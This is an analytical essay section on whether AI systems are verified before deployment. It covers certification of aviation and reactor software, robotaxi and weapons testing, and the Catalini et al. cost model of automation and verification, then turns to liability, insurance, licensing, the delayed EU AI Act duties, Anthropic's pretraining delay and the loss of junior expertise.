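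This approach suits a technology that changes every few months, and it requires evidence before sale as well as after. But a safety case's reliability depends on the auditor's ability to find its flaws, and the company that writes it knows far more about the car than the auditor does. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the related global technical regulation took about ten years to finalise. By then, Waymo had been carrying passengers for more than five years.

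### Certifying software for aircraft, trains and reactors

Aviation regulators solved part of this problem decades ago by giving up on proof through testing. An airliner's critical systems should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, and it still holds.

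Regulators look at how engineers built the software. The engineers list what could go wrong and rank each function by the harm its failure could do. They write requirements for each function, then link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For the most critical functions, people other than the programmers must verify much of this work.

The tests must also show that every condition in the code matters. Suppose a program may reverse an engine's thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough:

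| On the ground | Lever pulled | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reverse thrust |
| No | Yes | Do nothing |
| Yes | No | Do nothing |

The last two rows each differ from the top row in a single condition, and that changes the result. Railway signalling and reactor protection have their own standards, which use similar methods.

This process works badly for a learned system. A neural network is mostly one long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, and a single input can run every line of its code. An engineer can therefore reach perfect coverage with one test and learn almost nothing. Engineers also can't trace a requirement to any particular number in the network. The requirement itself may be impossible to state, since nobody can define "a person on the track" as a range of pixel values.

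Mathematical proof works for some small networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks with only 300 artificial neurons each, built for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. For example, they proved that a network would not tell an aircraft to turn in certain situations. They could define these properties exactly because the inputs were a handful of quantities like distance and speed.

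The older methods can't catch a mistaken assumption in the requirements. Boeing's 737 MAX had certified conventional software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, but 346 people died in two crashes.

By 2026, regulators had accepted AI mainly in supporting roles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance in November 2025 for AI that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap starts with systems that stop learning before they enter service. In 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles that base the level of scrutiny on how independently the AI acts and what happens if it fails.

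| Field | Where AI advises | Where AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Searching plant documents, spotting worn equipment | Not in the systems that shut down a reactor |
| Chemical plants | Suggesting settings | Adjusting valves at a few plants |
| Power grids | Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | Charging and discharging batteries in response to prices |
| Railways | Finding defects in track | Trials of obstacle detection |
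| Aviation | Planning flights and maintenance | Drones and experimental aircraft |

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, but they don't belong in the last column because they run on conventional software, usually on tracks closed to pedestrians and other vehicles.

### A guard outside the AI

AI doesn't have to meet the strictest standard to control dangerous equipment if a separate, conventional system can stop it. In early 2022, an AI system from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves to keep a product pure. The plant's ordinary safety functions stayed in place, and in 2023 the owner adopted the AI permanently.

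A shutdown system greatly reduces the operating time needed to prove that an AI-controlled plant is safe. Suppose the AI pushes the plant past its limits once a year, and the shutdown system fails one time in 10,000 (both numbers are invented). An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. Proving that rate directly would take 30,000 years of operation. With the shutdown system, the owner only needs to show that the AI causes no more than one emergency a year, and three years without one would be enough. Engineers can certify the shutdown system's failure rate by the old methods.

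This works only if the two systems fail independently. If both rely on the same broken sensor, the guard may do nothing when it is needed. The machine being controlled also needs a safe state it can enter. A train can stop and a reactor can shut down, although the reactor still needs cooling afterwards, but an aircraft in flight can't simply switch off.

A power grid has no such state either. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Voltage rose and generators disconnected to prevent damage, which made the problem worse for the generators still connected. AI didn't cause the blackout, but batteries that run similar software could all respond to a price at once, much like lenders that share a model.

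### Why weapons are hard to test

A robotaxi company collects data from millions of miles of driving a week, and an injured person nearly always tells someone. But armies fight rarely, keep most of their results secret, and often can't find out whom a weapon killed. If a system decides that a vehicle is civilian and leaves it alone, nobody may ever learn whether it was right.

The American Patriot air defence system shows that rare failures can matter more than average performance. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries faced nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system's software mistook two of those aircraft for missiles, and the batteries shot them down, killing three people. That is one fatal error in about 20,000 sorties. To show beforehand that the error rate was below that, the army would have needed about 60,000 realistic test flights,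 more than friendly aircraft flew in the war.

Weapons, unlike vehicles in traffic, also face opponents who look for ways to fool them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a trial in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot had learned what walking people look like, so any earlier record of successful detection would have been useless once the marines changed their behaviour. For weapons, the count of trials therefore starts again with each new enemy tactic, as well as with each new version of the software.

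Military policy reflects this difficulty. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires developers to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and to test them again after significant changes. The weapons must allow commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. But the deputy defence secretary can waive those reviews when there is an urgent military need, and some defensive systems are exempt from them.

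The US military can test carefully when it has time. In a programme that put AI in control of a modified F-16 fighter, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, with safety pilots on board throughout. In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. But in 2025 the Pentagon cut its independent office for operational testing from 94 people to 46.

### Deployment in war

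In Ukraine, the pressure to deploy is immediate. Radio jamming cuts the link between many drones and their pilots, so Ukrainian companies have added software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that the software raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about 11 drones to hit eight vehicles, instead of about 53.

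Those hit rates measure how reliably the drone reaches the object it locked on to, which is the easier half of the problem. They are little evidence of how often that object was a legitimate target. This gap is tolerable as long as a person picks the target, but it becomes much more serious if the drone chooses for itself. A country under attack may still reasonably decide that waiting for better evidence would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

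Having a person make the decision doesn't always supply the missing check. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the magazine's sources, officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. After that, the sources said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target. Israel's military disputes this account and says its analysts examine targets independently. If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, and a 20-second review would have caught few of those errors.

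International rules for autonomous weapons are well behind. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

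Nine days later, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring together the US military's drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for starting operations. If both schedules hold, the command will have been running for more than a year before the Geneva text is finished. Governments would then have to adopt the text, and there would need to be a way to check that they comply.

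### Robots in factories

Factory robots used to work behind fences, which avoided the problem. A gate or light beam cuts the power when someone comes near, so the robot's software hardly matters for safety. Robots that work beside people have limits on speed and force instead.

Learned systems are now entering this setting. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate covers one task at one company, and would mean about 20 failures in a shift of 500 parts. It doesn't distinguish dropping a part from hitting a worker's head, so it doesn't bound the rate of rare, serious failures.

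The usual safeguard, a safety system that cuts the robot's power, also works less well for humanoids. A robot arm bolted to the floor stops when it loses power, but a humanoid may fall on someone.

### Why the checks came first in some fields

| Work | Level needed | Level reached by late 2026 | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's city driving | Rare-failure bound | A bound for serious injuries, but not for deaths | Launch, then checks, then most of the expansion |
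| Other robotaxis | Rare-failure bound | Unknown without mileage | Deployment |
| Reactor shutdown and airliner controls | Rare-failure bound | None for learned systems | Checks, so AI stays out |
| Plant control with a separate guard | Reliability measurement for the AI | Reached at individual plants | Checks |
| Factory humanoids | Rare-failure bound near people | Reliability measurement for single tasks | Too early to say |
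| Autonomous weapons | Rare-failure bound, and alignment evidence for systems that plan | Partial reliability measurement | Deployment |

Who has to give permission explains more of this pattern than the size of the possible harm does, since weapons have some of the highest stakes and the weakest checks. An airline can't fly passengers on software that the regulator hasn't approved, and a nuclear operator can't change a shutdown system on its own authority. So when nobody knew how to certify a learned system, regulators didn't approve one. A defence ministry, by contrast, buys the weapon, writes the testing rules and can waive its own reviews.

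American robotaxis fall in between. Waymo published its mileage though no federal rule required it to, probably in part because it feared what a single crash could do to the company. Uber's self-driving programme never recovered after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged an injured woman in 2023. But Tesla faces the same regulator and much the same risk and has been far less open, so companies evidently still have a lot of choice about how much to disclose.

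Waiting also does much more harm to some people than to others. A power company that keeps conventional controls for another five years loses a little efficiency, but an army whose drones are brought down by jamming loses soldiers that week, and its enemy may not be waiting. The checks that work best in the other fields, such as published failure counts and outside inspection, would also reveal the weapon's weaknesses to an enemy.

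## Do companies wait for checks before they deploy?

Where no regulator has to approve an AI system, the firm decides whether to wait for better checks, and the worry about timing assumes that it won't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers the fullest economic argument for that assumption. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do.) Its model compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of checking the result.

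### Two costs and four zones

The cost to automate a task is

c_A = H/(K × (A + P))

where H is how much information the task demands, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private data. A firm can profitably automate a task when this cost is below the wage it would otherwise pay. Computing power and data keep growing, so the cost keeps falling.

The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t/S

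where w is the checker's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the checker's expertise. If the same expert checks both, a loan that takes three years to go bad costs about 1,100 times as much to verify as code whose faults show within a day. The loan file doesn't take 1,100 times as long to read, but the expert is answerable for the result the whole time. Expertise lowers the cost because an experienced lender can spot trouble early. However, experts' wages may rise faster than their expertise. If someone with twice the expertise charges three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

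A firm verifies a task only if doing so costs no more than its checking budget, B. The two limits divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from lending.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (payment schedules) | Runaway risk zone (approving long loans) |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone (inspecting a damaged house) | Pure tacit zone (choosing a business partner) |

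The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. It can understate the danger. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify, and 30 are both. The gap is only 10 points, but 30 tasks are in the runaway risk zone because they are cheap to automate but not affordable to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of that zone is what drives the risk.

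They expect the gap to widen, because computing power can grow much faster than the supply of experienced people. They also use the model to explain why AI first became popular for chat, images and code snippets, which people can check in seconds. That fits the view that a lack of checks slows adoption, at least at first.

The model is purely theoretical, so it can explain how a dangerous gap might open but isn't evidence that one has. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how many real tasks fall in each zone, and they take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. In the core model, the amount of work AI does grows with computing power, so no firm decides to hold back.

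### Does checking have to take human time?

The claim that the gap widens depends on verification staying tied to human time. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes automatic, as with a software test, and count only the part that still needs people as verification.

The part of the checking left to people can be very small. For the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis released in November 2026, Lean checked all 17 million lines, and people only had to judge whether the formal statement was the right one. Human time was still essential, but it barely limited how much mathematics AI could produce.

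The assumption that human time limits verification is most accurate for output checks that a person has to do one at a time, such as reading legal briefs. To measure reliability, a company can have people check a random sample of 1,000 answers, and the sample needn't be larger if the system gives a billion answers instead of a million. The work grows instead with the number of new versions and customer groups to test. To put a bound on rare failures, a company usually needs more experience in the field, not more reviewers. Waymo's evidence on injuries came from the miles its cars drove, and more reviewers could not have produced it sooner. Nobody yet knows how to get enough evidence of alignment, the fourth level, with any amount of human time.

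Firms can also have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues assume that this makes systems drift away from what people intend much faster, because the two systems share blind spots. They don't measure how much faster. Suppose an AI gets one case in 100 wrong. A human checker who misses 10% of errors would reduce that to one in 1,000, while an AI checker that shares many of the first system's blind spots might miss half of them and reduce it only to one in 200. The AI checker would let through five times as many errors as the human, but half as many as having no check, which is the realistic alternative in the runaway risk zone. The danger is that the firm believes the error rate is one in 1,000 and gives the system more important work.

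### A firm that bears a fifth of the loss

Suppose automation saves a firm $40 a case, but one case in 1,000 fails and each failure costs $100,000. The expected loss from failures is $100 a case. If the firm bears all of it, automating would lose it $60 a case on average, so it keeps its human staff. If it bears only a fifth, its share is $20 a case, so it gains $20 a case on average and deploys. Over a million cases, the firm would expect to make $20 million while other people lose $80 million.

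Now suppose that the firm can buy a check for $25 a case that catches 90% of failures.

| Firm's gain per case | Bears all of the loss | Bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human staff | $0 | $0 |
| Automate without the check | −$60 | +$20 |
| Automate with the check | +$5 | +$13 |

The fully liable firm buys the check and automates. The other firm automates without the check, because the check costs $25 and would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $18. It would buy the check if the price fell below $18 or if its share of the loss rose above about 28%. The law can therefore change what firms do without making them pay for the whole loss, and research that makes checks cheaper can have the same effect as stricter liability.

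Competition favours the firm with less liability, which can skip the check, cut its price by up to $20 a case and still gain from automation. The fully liable firm saves only $5 a case by automating with the check. Catalini and colleagues add that checking produces tools and lessons that also benefit other firms, so each firm has a reason to leave the checking to its competitors.

Even full liability can fail to hold a firm back, for at least three reasons.

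- The firm may not know the failure rate. A trial of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of producing no failures at all. Without the check, automation pays for a fully liable firm only if fewer than one case in 2,500 fails, and it would take about 7,500 cases without a failure to show that.
- The loss may come late. If a firm expects a 10% yearly return on its money, a $100 loss ten years away counts as only about $39 today. That is just below the $40 saving, so the fully liable firm deploys.
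- The firm may be unable to pay. If one fault causes 1,000 failures at once, the claims come to $100 million. A firm worth $20 million can pay only a fifth of that, whatever the law requires.

All three are most likely in the work that is hardest to check, where failures are rare, delayed or shared by many cases.

### Who pays when AI is wrong

Courts often divide a loss between several parties. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to nearly twice the full compensation. Tesla said it would appeal. Punitive damages can evidently make a firm pay more than the full loss, but this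 verdict came six years after the crash, and most injured people never sue.

American courts have also had to decide whether suppliers of AI share responsibility with their customers. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, could be sued as an agent of the employers that used the software. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claims go ahead on behalf of a large group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. Suppliers are best placed to test their models, and they have more reason to do so if they can be liable for decisions made with them.

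Warnings can shift losses away from the company that deploys a system. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The journalist had checked the claim and never published it, so there was little harm to compensate. But if a warning is generally enough, a company could satisfy the law without making its system more reliable. In the Air Canada case, though, the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, even though the correct policy was elsewhere on its website.

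Whether companies wait for checks depends largely on whether the law requires proof of carelessness. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wants AI companies to be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and he opposes any law that would weaken existing liability (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei also thinks that liability alone can't ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees.

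In the worked example, a rule based on reasonable care can do as well as strict liability. A court would probably call the $25 check reasonable, since it prevents $90 of expected harm. A firm that buys the check gains $15 a case and owes nothing for the failures that remain, while a firm that skips it loses $60. But the court has to know which check a careful firm would have used. Where no adequate check exists, a firm can argue that it did everything possible, so the reasonable-care rule is weakest in the runaway risk zone. Strict liability avoids that problem, but it fails if the firm can't pay or nobody can trace the harm.

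The European Union is moving partly towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury and damaged property, but not purely financial losses, so it would do little for someone wrongly refused credit because of a model's output. The European Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

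### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make firms verify their systems, because an insurer wants to know the failure rate before it sets a price. In the example, a fair premium would be $100 a case without the check and $10 with it, so buying the $25 check would save the firm $65 overall. If the insurer charges every firm the same premium, the check saves the firm nothing, and insurance reduces the amount a careless firm pays for its failures.

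Some insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liability for AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business cover.

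An insurance exclusion makes a large company bear more of its own losses, so it should become more cautious. A small company with few assets may carry on as before and leave its victims without compensation. Insurers particularly fear losses that happen together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one supplier's mistake. Ten lenders using one model create the same risk, which supervisors fear and insurers may be unable to cover because many losses could happen at once.

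Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when a model performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Someone must measure the model's reliability before such a policy starts, so the insurance creates a check that might not otherwise exist. But an insurer that renews its policies every year has less reason to pay for evidence about failures that take ten years to appear.

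### Licences

Licensing laws can stop AI from working alone even where a firm would accept the risk. Only certain professionals may prescribe drugs or represent someone in court, and a professional who signs off on AI's work is usually held responsible for it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that rules and professional standards hold back AI in 19.6% of US labour time.

A state can lift a licensing barrier before it has strong evidence that an AI is reliable. In January 2026, Utah allowed the health company Doctronic to renew some routine prescriptions using AI, without a doctor approving each one. The state excluded riskier drugs, such as those that are often abused. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI. By the 3/n rule, 250 correct renewals would rule out an error rate above 1.2%. That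 is a useful measure of reliability, but 250 renewals are far too few to rule out rare failures. Anthropic had never observed Claude authorising drug refills, perhaps in large part because AI had lacked permission to do so.

Other states have gone in the opposite direction. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. People in Illinois can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot, because the law applies to services sold as therapy. Licensing controls who may offer a service under a professional name, but people can often get much the same advice from a service that doesn't use that name.

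Authorities may also act only after a product has been on sale for years. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000, probably less than a serious test would have cost.

### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act was supposed to make firms verify high-risk AI systems before selling them. It requires the makers of these systems to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026 to systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and in August 2027 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

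The EU postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12 in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited missing technical standards, slow appointments of national authorities and the burden on companies. The Act sets general goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to turn them into tests that a company can pass. The Commission had asked for these standards by April 2025, but the work ran into 2026. Its original plan tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other help, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The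 final law made those dates fixed.

The lack of checks delayed the duty to check but not the use of AI. A bank can deploy a credit model in 2026 that it would have had to document and test under the original timetable. Existing laws on data protection, discrimination and banking still apply, so the gap is only partial. An approval system like the FDA's would have delayed the use of AI instead, because a company can't sell a product under such a system until it has supplied the evidence.

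### Do institutions slow AI down anyway?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that society does wait for checks. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. They think adoption is especially slow for highly consequential tasks because of safety concerns.

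Part of their evidence is a collection of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, most of which relied on simple methods that are decades old. The low use of generative AI for prescribing and evaluating patients also supports their argument, as does the fact that regulators have kept learned systems out of the critical controls of reactors and airliners.

Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a tool from the health records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They use it to show why hospitals should be careful with AI that looks accurate in its maker's own tests. But the tool is also a strong counterexample to the claim that institutions wait for checks before they deploy AI. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers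 had deployed it since 2017. The tool didn't need FDA review, and no formal system monitored how well it worked at different sites.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the tool on about 38,000 hospital stays. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The verification lag was therefore about four years, for a tool used on patients who could die within days. A hospital could have run the same test on its own records much earlier, since doctors learn fairly soon whether a patient has sepsis, but nobody was required to.

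Other institutions have been just as quick to deploy. Officials kept Robodebt running after tribunals had ruled against it, and armies deploy weapons with far less evidence than an airline would need. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their health, although no regulator approved the chatbots for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the popularity of AI companions and some of their harmful effects surprised most observers. They add that some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not materialised.

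Institutions slow AI where a product needs approval or certification before use, as drugs and aircraft do. They slow it much less in cases like the counterexamples, where the product arrives without that step, as a general chatbot, a feature of existing software or a purchase by the government itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about some of the most dangerous work, but their view is too general as a rule for high-stakes settings.

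Their more recent paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), puts less weight on predicting delay. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They treat bottlenecks as things to study and, where possible, improve. For example, clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. In the model's terms, replacing some of it would shorten the feedback delay and allow more work to be both automated and verified.

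Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. If a system would prevent more harm than it causes, each year spent collecting evidence leads to avoidable deaths, and a firm or regulator that counts only the system's failures will wait too long.

They also see AI as limited by a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasts, AI will be slow to take over the work that is hardest to check, because it does that work badly. But poor performance doesn't always prevent adoption, as the sepsis tool showed.

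### Anthropic's delays

In late November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said that no incident had prompted the decision and argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to get safely through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

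*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

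Amodei notes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so waiting six weeks could use up much of a company's lead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors objected to the wait.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is much smaller than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, all of which are medians with wide uncertainty.

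| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |

A week's delay in pretraining therefore postpones dangerous capabilities by less than half a day, mainly because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of this effect is slightly too low. The repeated 14-day wait has a larger effect because it slows the process by which each AI model helps build the next. The figures for this wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

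Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to tell.

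The delay shows that a developer can hold back without a law or an accident forcing it to. But the company chose the standard, judges whether it has met the standard, and can decide when to resume. It is also waiting for better alignment, but has no check that could show when alignment is good enough. Lifland argues that, given the current state of risk assessment, decisions to block a model would involve disputed judgements whoever made them. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block models anyway, along with mandatory testing and evaluators inside every leading company. Lifland supports those measures but thinks many years of slowdown are needed, which would probably require an agreement with China.

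### Fewer juniors, fewer future checkers

Companies that do wait will still need people able to check the work. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI removes the entry-level jobs in which people learn to do that, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, the stock of human expertise settles at

S = (work + practice)/d

where work is the time people spend on routine tasks, practice is time spent on simulated ones, and d is the rate at which expertise fades. If AI takes over the routine work and nothing replaces it, expertise shrinks and verification becomes more expensive.

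Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. In a pessimistic case where all routine work fell by 16% and no other practice replaced it, expertise would eventually fall by 16% too, and the cost to verify work would rise by 19%. A firm that could afford to verify work with a feedback delay of 12 months could then afford only about 10. If expertise fades by 10% a year, half of this change would take about seven years.

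That problem will develop slowly compared with the growth in work to be checked. At the software company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled in just over a year. The shortage of people starting work in 2026 will be most serious in the 2030s, when they would have become senior. By then, AI may have changed what checkers need to know.

The payroll data also can't show that anyone has lost expertise, mainly because they measure jobs rather than skill. A relative decline can mean that other employment grew faster, and some of the missing junior workers may have found work in occupations where they learn just as much. Employers could also be delaying hiring instead of ending it.

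In an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, mostly junior, learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those who worked by hand, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Some of those with AI did much better because they asked it for explanations instead of just taking its code. So people with access to AI can still learn to check its work, but just taking its code, which is the easiest way to use it, probably prevents them from learning to do so.

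The other study suggests that experienced people can lose skill as well. Before doctors at four Polish centres began using an AI detection tool, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The 2025 study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If AI did cause the drop, checkers can lose skill within months, long before a shortage of juniors has any effect.

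Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. Airlines use simulators to train pilots for engine failures that few of them will ever face, and AI could produce unlimited difficult loan files or faulty code for trainees. Catalini and colleagues warn that if a task can be simulated perfectly, AI can learn it too, so practice is most useful for rare cases that no simulation fully captures. They also point out that experts' corrections become training data for the systems that will replace them. Training would also cost employers more. Juniors' routine work used to pay for much of their education, but a bank that trains them only as future checkers bears the full cost and may lose them to a competitor.
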